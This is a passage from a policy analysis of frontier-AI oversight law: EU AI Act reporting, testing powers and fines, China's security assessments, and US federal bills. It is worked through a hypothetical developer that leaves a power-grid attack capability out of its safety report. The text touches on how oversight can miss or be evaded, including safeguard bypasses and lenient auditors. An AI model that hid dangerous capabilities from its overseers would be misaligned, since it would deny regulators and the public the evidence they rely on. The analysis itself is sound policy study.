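European officials can learn about a training run before it starts. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Larkfield's cluster would pass that figure on the third day of training. If the company approved the run on February 1 and planned to sell the model in Europe, its notice would be due by February 15, before the run began in March. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar requirement.

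The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation of the model's design, training compute and red-team tests, and give it to the AI Office on request.

A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it is complying with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, but it still has to obey the act.

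A company that has signed the safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains test results, with random samples of what the model was asked and how it responded, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Larkfield's report would reach officials in September, no earlier than its public summary in California. But officials would see the evidence behind the summary and could ask for more samples if the first ones seemed unrepresentative.

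The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. If someone stole Larkfield's weights, the company would have to report it in Europe within five days, even if nobody had been hurt.

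On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Under Article 91 of the act, it can demand documents and other information, but it must give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's ordinary software interface or, if necessary, access to the source code. Ball and Frazier questioned whether the DPA's power to demand information extends to the model itself, and the act explicitly grants that access. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from sale.

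The Commission can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing to let officials test a model. A fine of 3 percent of Larkfield's $20 billion revenue would be $600 million. If officials had a 2 percent chance of discovering and punishing an omission, as in the earlier example, the expected fine would be $12 million, compared with $20,000 under SB 53. Both are less than the $100 million Larkfield hoped to gain by leaving out the grid attack. However, the chance of discovery and punishment should be higher in Europe, because officials there can repeat the test and do not need a criminal conviction.

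The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives the AI Office an early opportunity to use these powers. A large fine would probably take much longer, since the developer could challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Officials can also inspect a service and require the company to explain the source and amount of its training data, how the data was labeled and how its algorithms work. Anyone who learns trade secrets during an inspection must keep them confidential.

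By the end of March 2025, the regulator had announced that 346 services had completed the process. But the assessments focus on the content users receive, especially about politics. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for large sets of test questions and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. Assessors could delay a launch over an answer about the Communist Party yet might pay little attention to the model's ability to attack power grids. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so officials would not necessarily hear about a model like Larkfield's in July.

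### Federal bills in the United States

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation without yet replacing it. In December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 has remained in force, though Congress could override it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would do so in part. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows much of SB 53, including the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, the public frameworks and the 15-day deadline. Reports would go to CAISI, the federal center that already tests models. State attorneys general could also ask to receive them, and could sue developers that broke the law.

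The draft would make many more incidents reportable. It does not require death, injury or major damage, so any unauthorized access to weights, loss of control of a model or "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" would count. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify. But users constantly get past models' safeguards, and each time is arguably a failure of a risk-mitigation measure. Unless the Commerce Department narrowed the definition by rule, CAISI could receive so many trivial reports that its staff missed the important ones.

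Fines would also grow by up to $1 million for each day of delay, so Larkfield could owe up to $60 million for a report 60 days late.

The draft's most important addition is a requirement for independent audits. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire an organization licensed by CAISI and give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Unlike an official who has only Larkfield's report, an auditor reading its logs could discover a test that the company had left out. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would then have seven days to respond.

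The developer chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. CAISI could revoke the auditor's license, but people harmed by a model could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. They can verify how often a model reached the grid controls, but they have no accepted way to weigh that danger against benefits such as cheaper medical research.

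The draft would exempt audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act and bar any government from regulating an activity with information that companies provided to CAISI about it. Taken literally, the bar would partly supply the limit on use that section 705 lacks. But the same part of the draft directs CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General, so a developer could not be sure which of its disclosures were protected.

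In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate models after release. California's SB 53 covers both stages, so its quarterly summaries about internal use would probably lapse, but its public reports at release might survive. The draft gives CAISI 180 days to start accepting incident reports and developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, but it does not delay the override of state law. Some of California's reporting duties could therefore end months before the federal replacements began. The federal duties would expire three years after the act became law, which leaves time for about four regular audits.

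Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on June 25, is narrower. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which models the bill covers and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Because the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents, officials could learn of Larkfield's grid result in July. The department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers, who would benefit from high ones.

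In September, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a disclosure law that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has long policed companies' statements to consumers, but its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic might make developers wary of telling it much.

Other bills would require developers to disclose information before selling a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing an advanced model, and the department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials more complete evidence than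 any of the other proposals, but a single theft from the department could expose several companies' models.

Like the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered another plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator at Larkfield might have heard about the grid attack the same day, without waiting for a report, and could have asked the red team what it had left out. But evaluators who depend on a company for access and daily cooperation may become reluctant to criticize it.

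David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A company as large as Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that a smaller competitor cannot. This objection is strongest against the waiting period and the power to block training, and weaker against reporting. BIS estimated that even its proposed quarterly rule would take each company only a few hundred hours a year, and the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.
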